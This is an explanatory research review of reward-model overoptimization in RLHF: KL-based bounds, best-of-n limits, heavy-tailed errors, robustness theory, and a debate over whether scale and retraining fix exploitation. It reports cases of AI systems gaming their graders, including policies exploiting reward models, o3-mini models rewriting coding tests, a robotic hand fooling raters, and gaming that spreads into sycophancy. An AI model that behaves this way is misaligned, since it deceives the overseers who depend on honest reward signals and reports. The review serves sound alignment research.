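A language model judge then compared answers from the 8-billion-parameter policies on about 1,800 prompts. It rated the policies trained against hardened reward models better in about 46% of comparisons and the other policies better in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The average advantage was 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2. The differences were statistically significant at both penalty strengths, but the test accounts only for variation between prompts, not between training runs.

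The gain is small and does not show that the undefended reward model was being badly exploited. Policies trained against that model still beat the starting policy, by 56% to 39% under the weaker penalty. Smaller drift does not prove less exploitation either, because a policy can exploit a reward model without moving far, and the team did not compare policies at equal KL. The team also had no gold reward for detecting a decline, and the judge may share some of the reward models' biases.

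Bukharin and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on the attacks mainly made policy training more stable. Policies trained against the retrained model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before they got worse. When the researchers measured true reward with a gold model, the best policy was only slightly better than without retraining. So retraining helps mainly because developers can't tell exactly when to stop training.

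Tamber and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that a reward model's robustness is separate from its accuracy. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had slightly worse validation loss than the undefended model (0.158 against 0.157) and the same accuracy on RewardBench 2 (70.3%), but the judge preferred the policies trained with it. This seems to be an exception to Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so the difference came from the training method. No one has yet repeated the comparison across a range of sizes.

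## What theory says about when optimization acts like a shift and when like an attack

A policy that stays close to its starting point mostly writes answers like those the reward model trained on, so the reward model's average error on those answers limits the damage. A policy that has moved far enough can write almost only the answers that the reward model overrates most, however rare they were at first. The calculations below show when the first case turns into the second, and how much a larger reward model helps in each. In them, an answer's error is its proxy reward minus its gold reward, so a positive error means the reward model overrates the answer.

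### How much error best-of-n can pick up

Best-of-n can return an answer only if at least one of the n draws produces it. If the starting policy writes answer y with probability π₀(y), best-of-n therefore returns y with probability at most n·π₀(y). Answers near the top of the ranking become almost n times as likely, while the rest gain less or become rarer. By Beirami and colleagues' exact formula, best-of-16 makes an answer with a median score about 2,000 times less likely.

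Multiplying each answer's absolute error by its probability and adding up gives

average |error| under best-of-n ≤ n × average |error| under the starting policy

If the reward model's scores are off by 0.01 on average, the scores of the answers that best-of-16 picks can't be off by more than 0.16 on average. A larger reward model with half the average error halves this limit. The limit holds even if an adversary chose where to put the errors. So under light optimization, improving the reward model's average accuracy, as scale does, protects the user.

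*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a related guarantee that the average error under best-of-n is at most ε√n, where ε is the root-mean-square error under the starting policy. This holds because best-of-n raises the average squared error at most n-fold, and an average error can't exceed the root-mean-square error. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.2 for best-of-16. At best-of-400 it reaches 1, the largest possible error, and is no longer informative. Halving ε moves that point to best-of-1,600.

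For best-of-n, this guarantee is close to the best possible. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-n falls short of a good policy by about ε√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The harmful errors in these cases are on answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

Drawing more answers also raises the chance that one of them is good. When the team balanced this benefit against the growing error, the best n was roughly proportional to ε^(−2/3). Halving ε raises the best n by only about 60% and cuts the guaranteed shortfall by about 37%. The team also proposed an alternative to best-of-n that limits how much more probable any answer can become, no matter how many answers the policy draws. On grade-school math problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, but accuracy under the alternative did not decline.

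### A limit in terms of KL divergence

Reinforcement learning has no n to cap the change in probability, so a guarantee for it needs an assumption about how the errors are distributed. The usual one is that they are sub-Gaussian with spread σ, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, if ē is the average error under the starting policy, then for every number t

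E[exp(t(error − ē))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2), with answers drawn from π₀

The derivation compares averages under the starting policy π₀ with averages under the optimized policy π. For any function f of the answer,

E under π₀ of exp(f) ≥ E under π of exp(f − log(π/π₀)) ≥ exp(E under π of f − KL)

The first inequality reweights the answers by their probability under π. The second holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms gives

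E under π of f ≤ KL + log(E under π₀ of exp(f))

Now set f = t(error − ē) for a positive t. The last term is then at most t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

excess error ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

where the excess error is how far the average error under π exceeds ē. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, which leaves

excess error ≤ σ√(2·KL)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved this inequality for rewards, and Aouad and colleagues used the same steps to bound the gain in gold reward. The proof also works for errors.

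The gain in gold reward is the gain in proxy reward minus the excess error, so the bound also guarantees a minimum gain in gold reward. Suppose that proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that the errors have σ = 0.5. Best-of-16 raises the average proxy reward by 1.77 at a KL of 1.8 nats. The excess error is at most 0.96, so the gold reward rises by at least 0.81. Best-of-1,000 raises the proxy reward by 3.24 with an excess error of at most 1.72, so the gold reward rises by at least 1.52. Errors like these can reduce the gain but can't push the gold reward below its starting level.

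This result depends on thin tails. For somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh's limit becomes σ√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c depends on how heavy the tail is. With σ = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the c·KL term is smaller than the first term at 1.8 nats, the KL for best-of-16, but larger beyond 12.5 nats. A reward model could therefore look safe under best-of-16 and still have errors that dominate after a long run of reinforcement learning.

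### Rare answers with large errors

The σ in this bound can be far larger than the typical error that a standard test measures. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one answer in 10,000, which it overrates by 10 points, enough to beat any ordinary answer. The table compares it with a reward model for which such answers are ten times rarer:

| | Exploitable answers: 1 in 10,000 | Exploitable answers: 1 in 100,000 |
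|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Smallest σ for which the errors are sub-Gaussian | 2.33 | 2.08 |
| Chance that best-of-16 meets one | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| Chance that best-of-1,000 meets one | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Chance that best-of-60,000 meets one | 99.8% | 45% |
| KL needed to write one 10% of the time | 0.6 nats | 0.8 nats |
| KL needed to write nothing else | 9.2 nats | 11.5 nats |

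If exploitable answers make up 1 in 10,000 of the original policy's outputs, a policy that writes only those answers, in their original proportions, makes each one 10,000 times as probable. The log probability ratio is then log(10,000) for every answer it writes, so its KL divergence from the original policy is 9.2 nats. If the exploitable answers were ten times rarer, the KL would increase by only log(10), or 2.3 nats.

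For light best-of-n, the second reward model is about ten times safer than the first, and its root-mean-square error is 68% lower. But σ, which governs the limit under heavier optimization, is only 11% lower, so a policy has to move only a little further to exploit the second model completely. Developers might not notice the problem in either model, because if one in 10,000 answers is exploitable, a test on 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of including none of them.

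The amount of optimization therefore determines which kind of robustness matters. While n is small compared with 10,000, the policy rarely produces the bad answers, and what matters is how rare they are. Once the policy can move 10 nats or more in KL divergence, whether such answers exist at all matters much more, as it does under an attack. KL adds up over tokens, so a 300-token answer reaches 15 nats if each token contributes only 0.05.

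The KL figures show what a policy could do, which training may not find. But if each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an exploit, a run that samples a million answers would produce the exploit about a hundred times, and each high reward makes it more probable.

### When errors have heavy tails

The policies in the table need more KL to exploit the reward model more. This can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, proves that a policy can then get arbitrarily high proxy reward with KL arbitrarily close to zero.

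The proof has the policy write answers with huge errors very occasionally. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for t of at least 1, so that errors above t average 1.5t. The policy raises the total probability of those answers to 1/√t and otherwise behaves as before:

| Error threshold, t | Original probability of a larger error | New probability | KL (nats) | Rise in average error |
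|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | about 15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.22 | about 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.034 | about 1,500 |

In each successive row, the policy gains more proxy reward with less KL. If gold rewards are light-tailed, its gold reward hardly changes, because it still produces ordinary answers nearly all the time. The same strategy fails with normally distributed errors, because answers with larger errors become rare so quickly that the KL grows with t.

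Best-of-n is safer here because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. The online post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* notes that when errors are heavy-tailed, a cap of this kind still yields a benefit but a KL limit doesn't. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the tails of the reward fall off like exp(−x^θ), the reward under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), up to a constant. For n = 1,000, that expression is 2.6 when θ = 2 (as for a normal distribution) and 48 when θ = 1/2 (a heavy tail). *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models the tail of the proxy scores separately for each prompt, which implies that a safe n for one prompt may be too large for another.

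It isn't clear that real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with high scores, but the best one was so improbable that training the chat model to write it 1% of the time would move it 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the original and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

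This makes unlimited gains at tiny KL look unlikely for those two reward models, but it doesn't exclude rare exploits. A sample of 16,000 answers would probably miss an exploit that occurs once in 100,000. Two reward models are also too few to show whether tails get lighter with size. Developers could rule out unlimited gains by limiting the possible scores, but a policy could still write only the exploitable answers at a KL of 9.2 nats. The one-sentence exploit that Tiwari and colleagues found earned the maximum reward on a scale capped at 1.

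Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty eventually raises the gold reward as far as one likes. In their counterexample, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes normally distributed errors on answers within one standard deviation of average quality and scores all others perfectly. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet strict selection favors middling answers with lucky errors over excellent ones, so quality never rises much above 1. (The paper gives the limiting quality as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

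Kwa and colleagues attribute the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between error and quality, because the reward models they tested themselves looked light-tailed. If they are right, it matters which answers a larger reward model still gets wrong, as well as how many.

### Features that predict well but break easily

The calculations don't settle whether rare, severe errors disappear as models grow. Research on image classifiers offers several reasons why they might not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers are vulnerable because they use features that are useful but not robust, meaning patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. For a label y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and it is robust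 if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each x.

To show that such features exist, the team altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, the images look unchanged and nearly all the labels look wrong. When the classes were chosen at random, a new classifier trained on these images still got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all the images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible content would choose the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The classifier must have learned something useful from the nearly invisible changes.

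The team also built a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained classifier used. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier, so the vulnerability came at least partly from the data.

This account gives little reason to expect scale alone to help. Ordinary training favors any feature that predicts the label, and a larger model can learn more such features, including fragile ones. More data of the same kind won't stop the model from relying on a feature that does predict the label, as answer length probably does. Changing the data or the training objective should work better, as it did when Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases.

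Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks on fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Reward models seem to have both fragile features and bugs. All five reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles overrated lists, which suggests a shared feature. The attacks that Bukharin and colleagues found for one Nemotron reward model failed on another, which suggests bugs. Comparing several reward models can expose bugs but not shared features. Neither Ilyas and colleagues nor *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* predicts whether bugs become rarer in larger models.

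The analogy with images is also imperfect, because a tiny edit to a photograph doesn't change its correct label, whereas an edit that raises an answer's score may improve the answer.

### How large a smooth model has to be

A more hopeful argument is that models are vulnerable because they are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. They prove that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

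L ≥ √(nd/p)

Fitting the examples at all takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n·d.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that keeps a smooth function close to its average on nearly all inputs. The chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels of +1 and −1 is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. The chance that at least one of them matches is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², or equivalently, unless L is at least √(nd/p), as the law states.

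Bubeck and Sellke compare this with earlier experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. If the images vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions, a robust model needs about one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, they estimate a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks researchers had trained for robustness at the time had at most about one billion. They call this comparison highly speculative.

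On this view, quadrupling the number of parameters halves the lowest possible L, so robustness requires scale. But the law doesn't guarantee that a large model will be smooth, because training may produce a rougher function that fits the data equally well.

The law may also have little bearing on reward models. Stiennon and colleagues had 64,832 comparisons. If the data had 1,000 effective dimensions, a figure invented for illustration, a smooth fit would need about 65 million parameters, and their smallest reward model already had 160 million. By the same calculation, the 26 million pairs behind the Skywork reward models would need 26 billion parameters, more than any of the three sizes that Tamber and colleagues attacked. Bubeck and Sellke also note that the law may not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. The WorldPM reward models were trained on each comparison only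 once, so they may never have fitted the noise in their labels.

Text is also made of discrete tokens, and nobody has established that the inputs to reward models satisfy isoperimetry. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that the proof depends on this assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that, without it, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. Even a perfectly smooth reward model could be easy to exploit. If its score rises gently with length, for example, a policy can keep raising the score by adding words.

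### How many inputs a model accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, blame the sheer variety of images that a network accepts as, say, a cat. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it saw a given class, and repeated this many times. They then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in, using the variances λ of the images along their principal directions:

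dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The set of images that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier assigns to a class had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 dimensions by the same measure, or 20 by another. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies exponentially more images as cats than a person would. Almost any photograph therefore lies close to some image that the network classifies as a cat.

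Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy accepted sets of inputs with lower dimensions, as the argument predicts, but even the most robust network's set had a dimension of about 250. Training on broad data didn't solve the problem. The images that CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did those it matched to a string of random letters. The researchers did not isolate the effect of model size. Their argument implies that a larger model becomes robust only if its training also shrinks the set of inputs it accepts, and that a modest reduction in dimension would leave the set far too large.

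Salvatore and colleagues leave language to future work but expect something similar. The high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found is at least consistent with that expectation.

For a policy, however, the number of bad answers that score highly matters less than their total probability under the starting policy. By the same calculation as for the rare exploits above, a policy needs 69 nats of KL divergence to write only gibberish that had a total probability of 10⁻³⁰, but 4.6 nats to write only answers that open with a stock phrase, if 1% of the starting policy's answers already did.

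## The dispute over whether scale will be enough

People have argued publicly since at least 2022 about whether larger models will stop being exploitable. Much of the argument took place in online comments, before most of the relevant experiments had been run. Both sides now largely accept that reward models of every current size have exploitable errors, but they disagree about how easily people can correct those errors during training.

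### An exchange in 2022

In an early exchange under an essay about whether AI systems would outdo people at long-term planning, a commenter warned that maximizing a learned score pushes answers toward extremes, where the score departs furthest from what it should measure. The commenter also cited attacks on programs that play Go as evidence that very capable systems can have simple weaknesses.

The reply was that the Go programs were tiny, with perhaps 10 million parameters, and that GPT-3 was much less vulnerable to adversarial examples than GPT-2. Researchers had hardly studied how adversarial robustness changes with scale, according to the reply, but the few available results showed it improving, and the theory based on isoperimetry implied that much larger models would be robust. On this view, years of broken defenses might only mean that small networks can't be defended.

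The first commenter answered that parameter counts aren't comparable between games and language, and that failed defenses for small models are no evidence that size will protect large ones. In the published comparisons of image classifiers, extra data lifted some models above the trend line under natural shift, but adversarial training helped far more than extra data under attack. Those comparisons varied the data, so the argument also assumed that larger models and more data have roughly the same effect.

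Later evidence supports the first commenter's main claim. Bukharin and colleagues' attack succeeded 79% of the time against a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so nobody can now dismiss such attacks as a problem only for small models. The evidence is less favorable to the assumption about data. Adding parameters moved classifiers along their trend line, whereas broader data could lift them above it, so the 2022 comparisons provided little evidence about the effect of size.

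The other side was right that little research existed. Later experiments show that size often improves robustness, but irregularly and sometimes not at all. The appeal to theory was weaker, because the isoperimetry result shows that large size is necessary for a smooth model, but not that it is sufficient. It is also unclear that small size was what held defenses back, since in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, a smaller image classifier trained on more images was more robust than a much larger one.

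### The argument that policies will exploit their helpers

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI applied the worry about adversarial attacks to AI safety methods in general. Most such methods use other models to train or check a main system. If those models are exploitable, the main system may learn to satisfy them without doing what its developers want.

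The risk depends on how much the main system gains from fooling the helper, how much computation it can use to do so, and what it can learn about the helper. A reward model is especially vulnerable because its score is the training signal, so training rewards the main system for exploiting it. A tool that only audits a finished model is safer, though developers bring back some of the same pressure if they keep adjusting the model until it passes. Gleave rated the risk of exploitation as high for RLHF and low to medium for training a model to imitate demonstrations. These ratings are subjective, but the difference between them follows from the incentives.

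The main system doesn't need to be sophisticated to exploit a reward model. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Starting from random play, the adversary began to win decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or after 6% against a version hardened against attack. Go should favor the defender, since a Go program is built to withstand an opponent.

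More computation during play gave KataGo only limited protection against adversaries. An early adversary won 99% of games when KataGo did no searching, but lost once KataGo examined 32 positions per move. A later adversary, which used a different weakness, still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than the 2,000 or so that are enough for strongly superhuman play.

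*Beyond the Board* (Wang and Gleave, 2024) tested three ways of defending the program, including training it on handpicked examples of the known attack. The defenses stopped the attacks they were designed for, but newly trained adversaries found different weaknesses.

The analogy between KataGo and reward models has limits. The Go adversaries were trained specifically to beat KataGo, with no restriction on how strangely they played. A policy starts out writing ordinary answers, and those answers may really be improving when its score rises. Ordinary reinforcement learning against reward models has produced far fewer outright bad answers than deliberate attacks.

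Gleave also argued that making systems more robust tends to make them less accurate, so the most capable systems at any time may be among the most vulnerable. One defended ImageNet classifier from 2022 reached 84% accuracy on ordinary images, which undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. The defenses that Tamber, Bukharin and their colleagues tried on reward models hardly changed accuracy on ordinary inputs, but those defenses were only partial, and stronger ones could reduce it more.

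Gleave accepted that more capable models are often more robust, but asked whether robustness improves as fast as capability. If it improves more slowly, the gap between the two widens even if each new model is harder to attack than the last. In March 2023 he knew of no quantitative scaling laws for robustness that could settle the question. Howe and colleagues have since compared how attack and defense grow for text classifiers. For reward models under optimization, the closest equivalent is still the 2022 experiment, which found that β declines as reward model size increases.

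Gleave gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A reward model could meet that standard and still give high scores to many padded or flattering answers.

### Correcting the reward model during training

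A commenter on Gleave's argument accepted that reward models have exploitable errors, but denied that RLHF needs robust ones. When a policy exploits an error, human raters see the resulting answers and mark them down, and developers retrain the reward model on the new labels. The reward model only has to score the current policy's answers well enough until the next update, and a KL penalty can limit how far the policy moves in the meantime.

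On this view, developers can correct poor robustness with more labels. Larger models generally learn more from each label, so scale would reduce the number needed.

The counterargument is that this could take too many labels. A modest number may be enough if one correction teaches the reward model to reject a whole family of exploits. But if people have to label most exploits individually, the number could grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy's answers directly. The critic later accepted that, for ordinary RLHF with regular retraining, the problem is mostly the number of labels needed, though the two sides still disagreed about how serious that is.

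Corrections have generalized in only some of the experiments since then. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on strings that had fooled it, the judge also almost stopped approving empty answers. With about 1,000 examples, Bukharin and colleagues stopped the attack they had trained against. But Tamber and colleagues' reward models remained vulnerable to context-guided word swaps after training on other edits, and KataGo's defenses failed against new adversaries.

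The claim that larger models are easier to correct also has partial support. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, although each round took more compute. In the 2022 experiment, larger reward models generally improved faster as data was added, but only above a minimum amount of data that was about the same for every size. The most relevant experiment would be to repeatedly retrain reward models of several sizes on the exploits a policy finds, and count the labels each size needs.

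A policy could also exploit the reward model faster than people can label its answers. This is a greater risk when the policy has to learn to do things no person has demonstrated, which may take a great deal of reinforcement learning, whereas bringing out abilities it already has may take little. The critic in the exchange doubted that developers would collect enough fresh data, because collecting it during training is slow and inconvenient.

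The critic suggested a more cautious procedure. Developers would train the policy for a while, have people label its answers, and retrain the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier checkpoint and repeat that stretch of training with the new reward model, moving on only once the raters approved of the results. The policy they kept would retain little of what it had learned while exploits were earning reward. This would take more labels than ordinary RLHF, and the number of extra labels would roughly measure how much more labeling poor robustness requires.

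The commenter who defended RLHF also suggested that developers could avoid the problem by using direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The critic guessed that the exploitation would then become implicit. The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms supports that guess, since it found a similar rise and fall in quality without a separate reward model.

### What k rounds of retraining would add

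The reward models in the 2022 experiment were never trained on the optimized policy's answers, so the experiment's curves describe training without correction. Gao and colleagues estimated the gain from retraining by applying their reinforcement learning law, R = d(α − β log d) with d = √KL, to each round separately.

Suppose that a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each. One round covers a distance of d/k and raises the gold reward by

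(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = (d/k) · (α − β log d + β log k)

Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which exceeds the result of a single round by βd·log k. The bonus grows with distance, because a policy that has moved further has more damage to avoid. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, βd·log 2.

The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 0.6 and a total distance of 4, or 16 nats. The reward model with the lower β stands for a larger one:

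| Rounds | KL per round (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 3.09 | 2.95 |

With one round, the better reward model leads by 0.28. A second round adds 0.69 to the worse one, so in this example retraining once helps more than the improvement in β. The lead also shrinks with each doubling. If the formula is roughly right, frequent retraining partly substitutes for a larger reward model.

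The last row can't be right, because the reward model that is more prone to overoptimization scores higher. When a round covers a distance of less than 1, log(d/k) is negative, so the penalty term adds reward instead of subtracting it. The formula implies that endless retraining would yield unlimited gold reward. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would cap the total at αd, but Gao and colleagues found that this form extrapolated worse. They expected the estimate to fail for very short rounds but did not know how short.

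They also made two simplifying assumptions. The first is that distances add up across rounds, so four rounds of 1 nat each take the policy 16 nats from its starting point. This fits their observation that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The second is that α and β stay the same, which requires each new reward model to judge the current policy's answers as well as the first one judged the original policy's. That becomes harder if the answers improve until people struggle to tell them apart. Reusing labels from earlier rounds could make it easier.

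### Errors that the raters share

Retraining can only remove errors that people notice. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters were fooled, so more labels of the same kind would have reinforced the trick.

More rounds could even shift exploitation toward such errors, because retraining removes the exploits that raters recognize and leaves the ones they miss. As with the user ratings behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update, a larger reward model wouldn't help. The commenter who defended RLHF conceded from the start that the method requires people themselves to withstand the policy's attempts to fool them.

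Developers can have AI models help raters, for example by criticizing an answer or debating its merits. Gleave rated these methods as no less exploitable than ordinary RLHF, because the assistants are also learned models. The assistants may still catch many errors that an unaided person would miss, but the methods fail when an answer fools both the person and the assistant.

### When the policy grows too

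Developers also train larger policies, which might find reward model errors faster than scaling the reward model removes them. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on misspecified rewards in varied environments. More capable agents often exploited the rewards more, and in some environments true performance dropped abruptly once agents passed a certain level of ability. Those rewards were formulas written by people, so they could not improve with scale as a learned reward model can.

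With learned reward models, policy size has mattered less. In the 2022 experiment, the larger policy overoptimized about as much as the smaller one. It had moved less far in KL after the same number of training steps, although Gao and colleagues thought it might use each step more efficiently. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results. Larger policies exploited a weak verifier at a similar rate to smaller ones, peaked earlier against reasoning judges, and exploited a math judge less, apparently because they could solve more of the problems without exploiting it.

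The amount of training may matter more than the size of the policy. In the earlier calculation, making exploitable answers ten times rarer raised the KL a policy needs to write only such answers from 9.2 to 11.5 nats. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, a policy reaches the higher figure with about 12% more training. Real training doesn't move directly toward the exploits, so the true increase could be much larger. But the calculation shows how a developer who uses a better reward model to justify a longer run could lose much of the benefit.

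A policy that manipulates its grader, as the o3-mini models did when they rewrote their coding tests, is a different kind of adversary. Gao and colleagues thought this ability might emerge abruptly. Experiments with two policy sizes, both too weak to manipulate a grader, can't rule that out.

### How much an uncorrected error costs

The two sides also disagreed about what happens when correction comes late. The defender of RLHF thought exploiting a reward model mostly produces a less useful policy. Such failures don't require a very capable model, so they should appear early, and companies have commercial reasons to fix them.

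The critic worried that even temporarily rewarding bad behavior could strengthen a policy's tendency to work against the developers' aims. Later corrections might remove that tendency, or they might only teach the policy to hide it better. In the second case, the errors would do harm that collecting more labels would not undo.

Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, which gives the critic some support. But the finding doesn't show whether retraining would have removed the sycophancy or hidden it.
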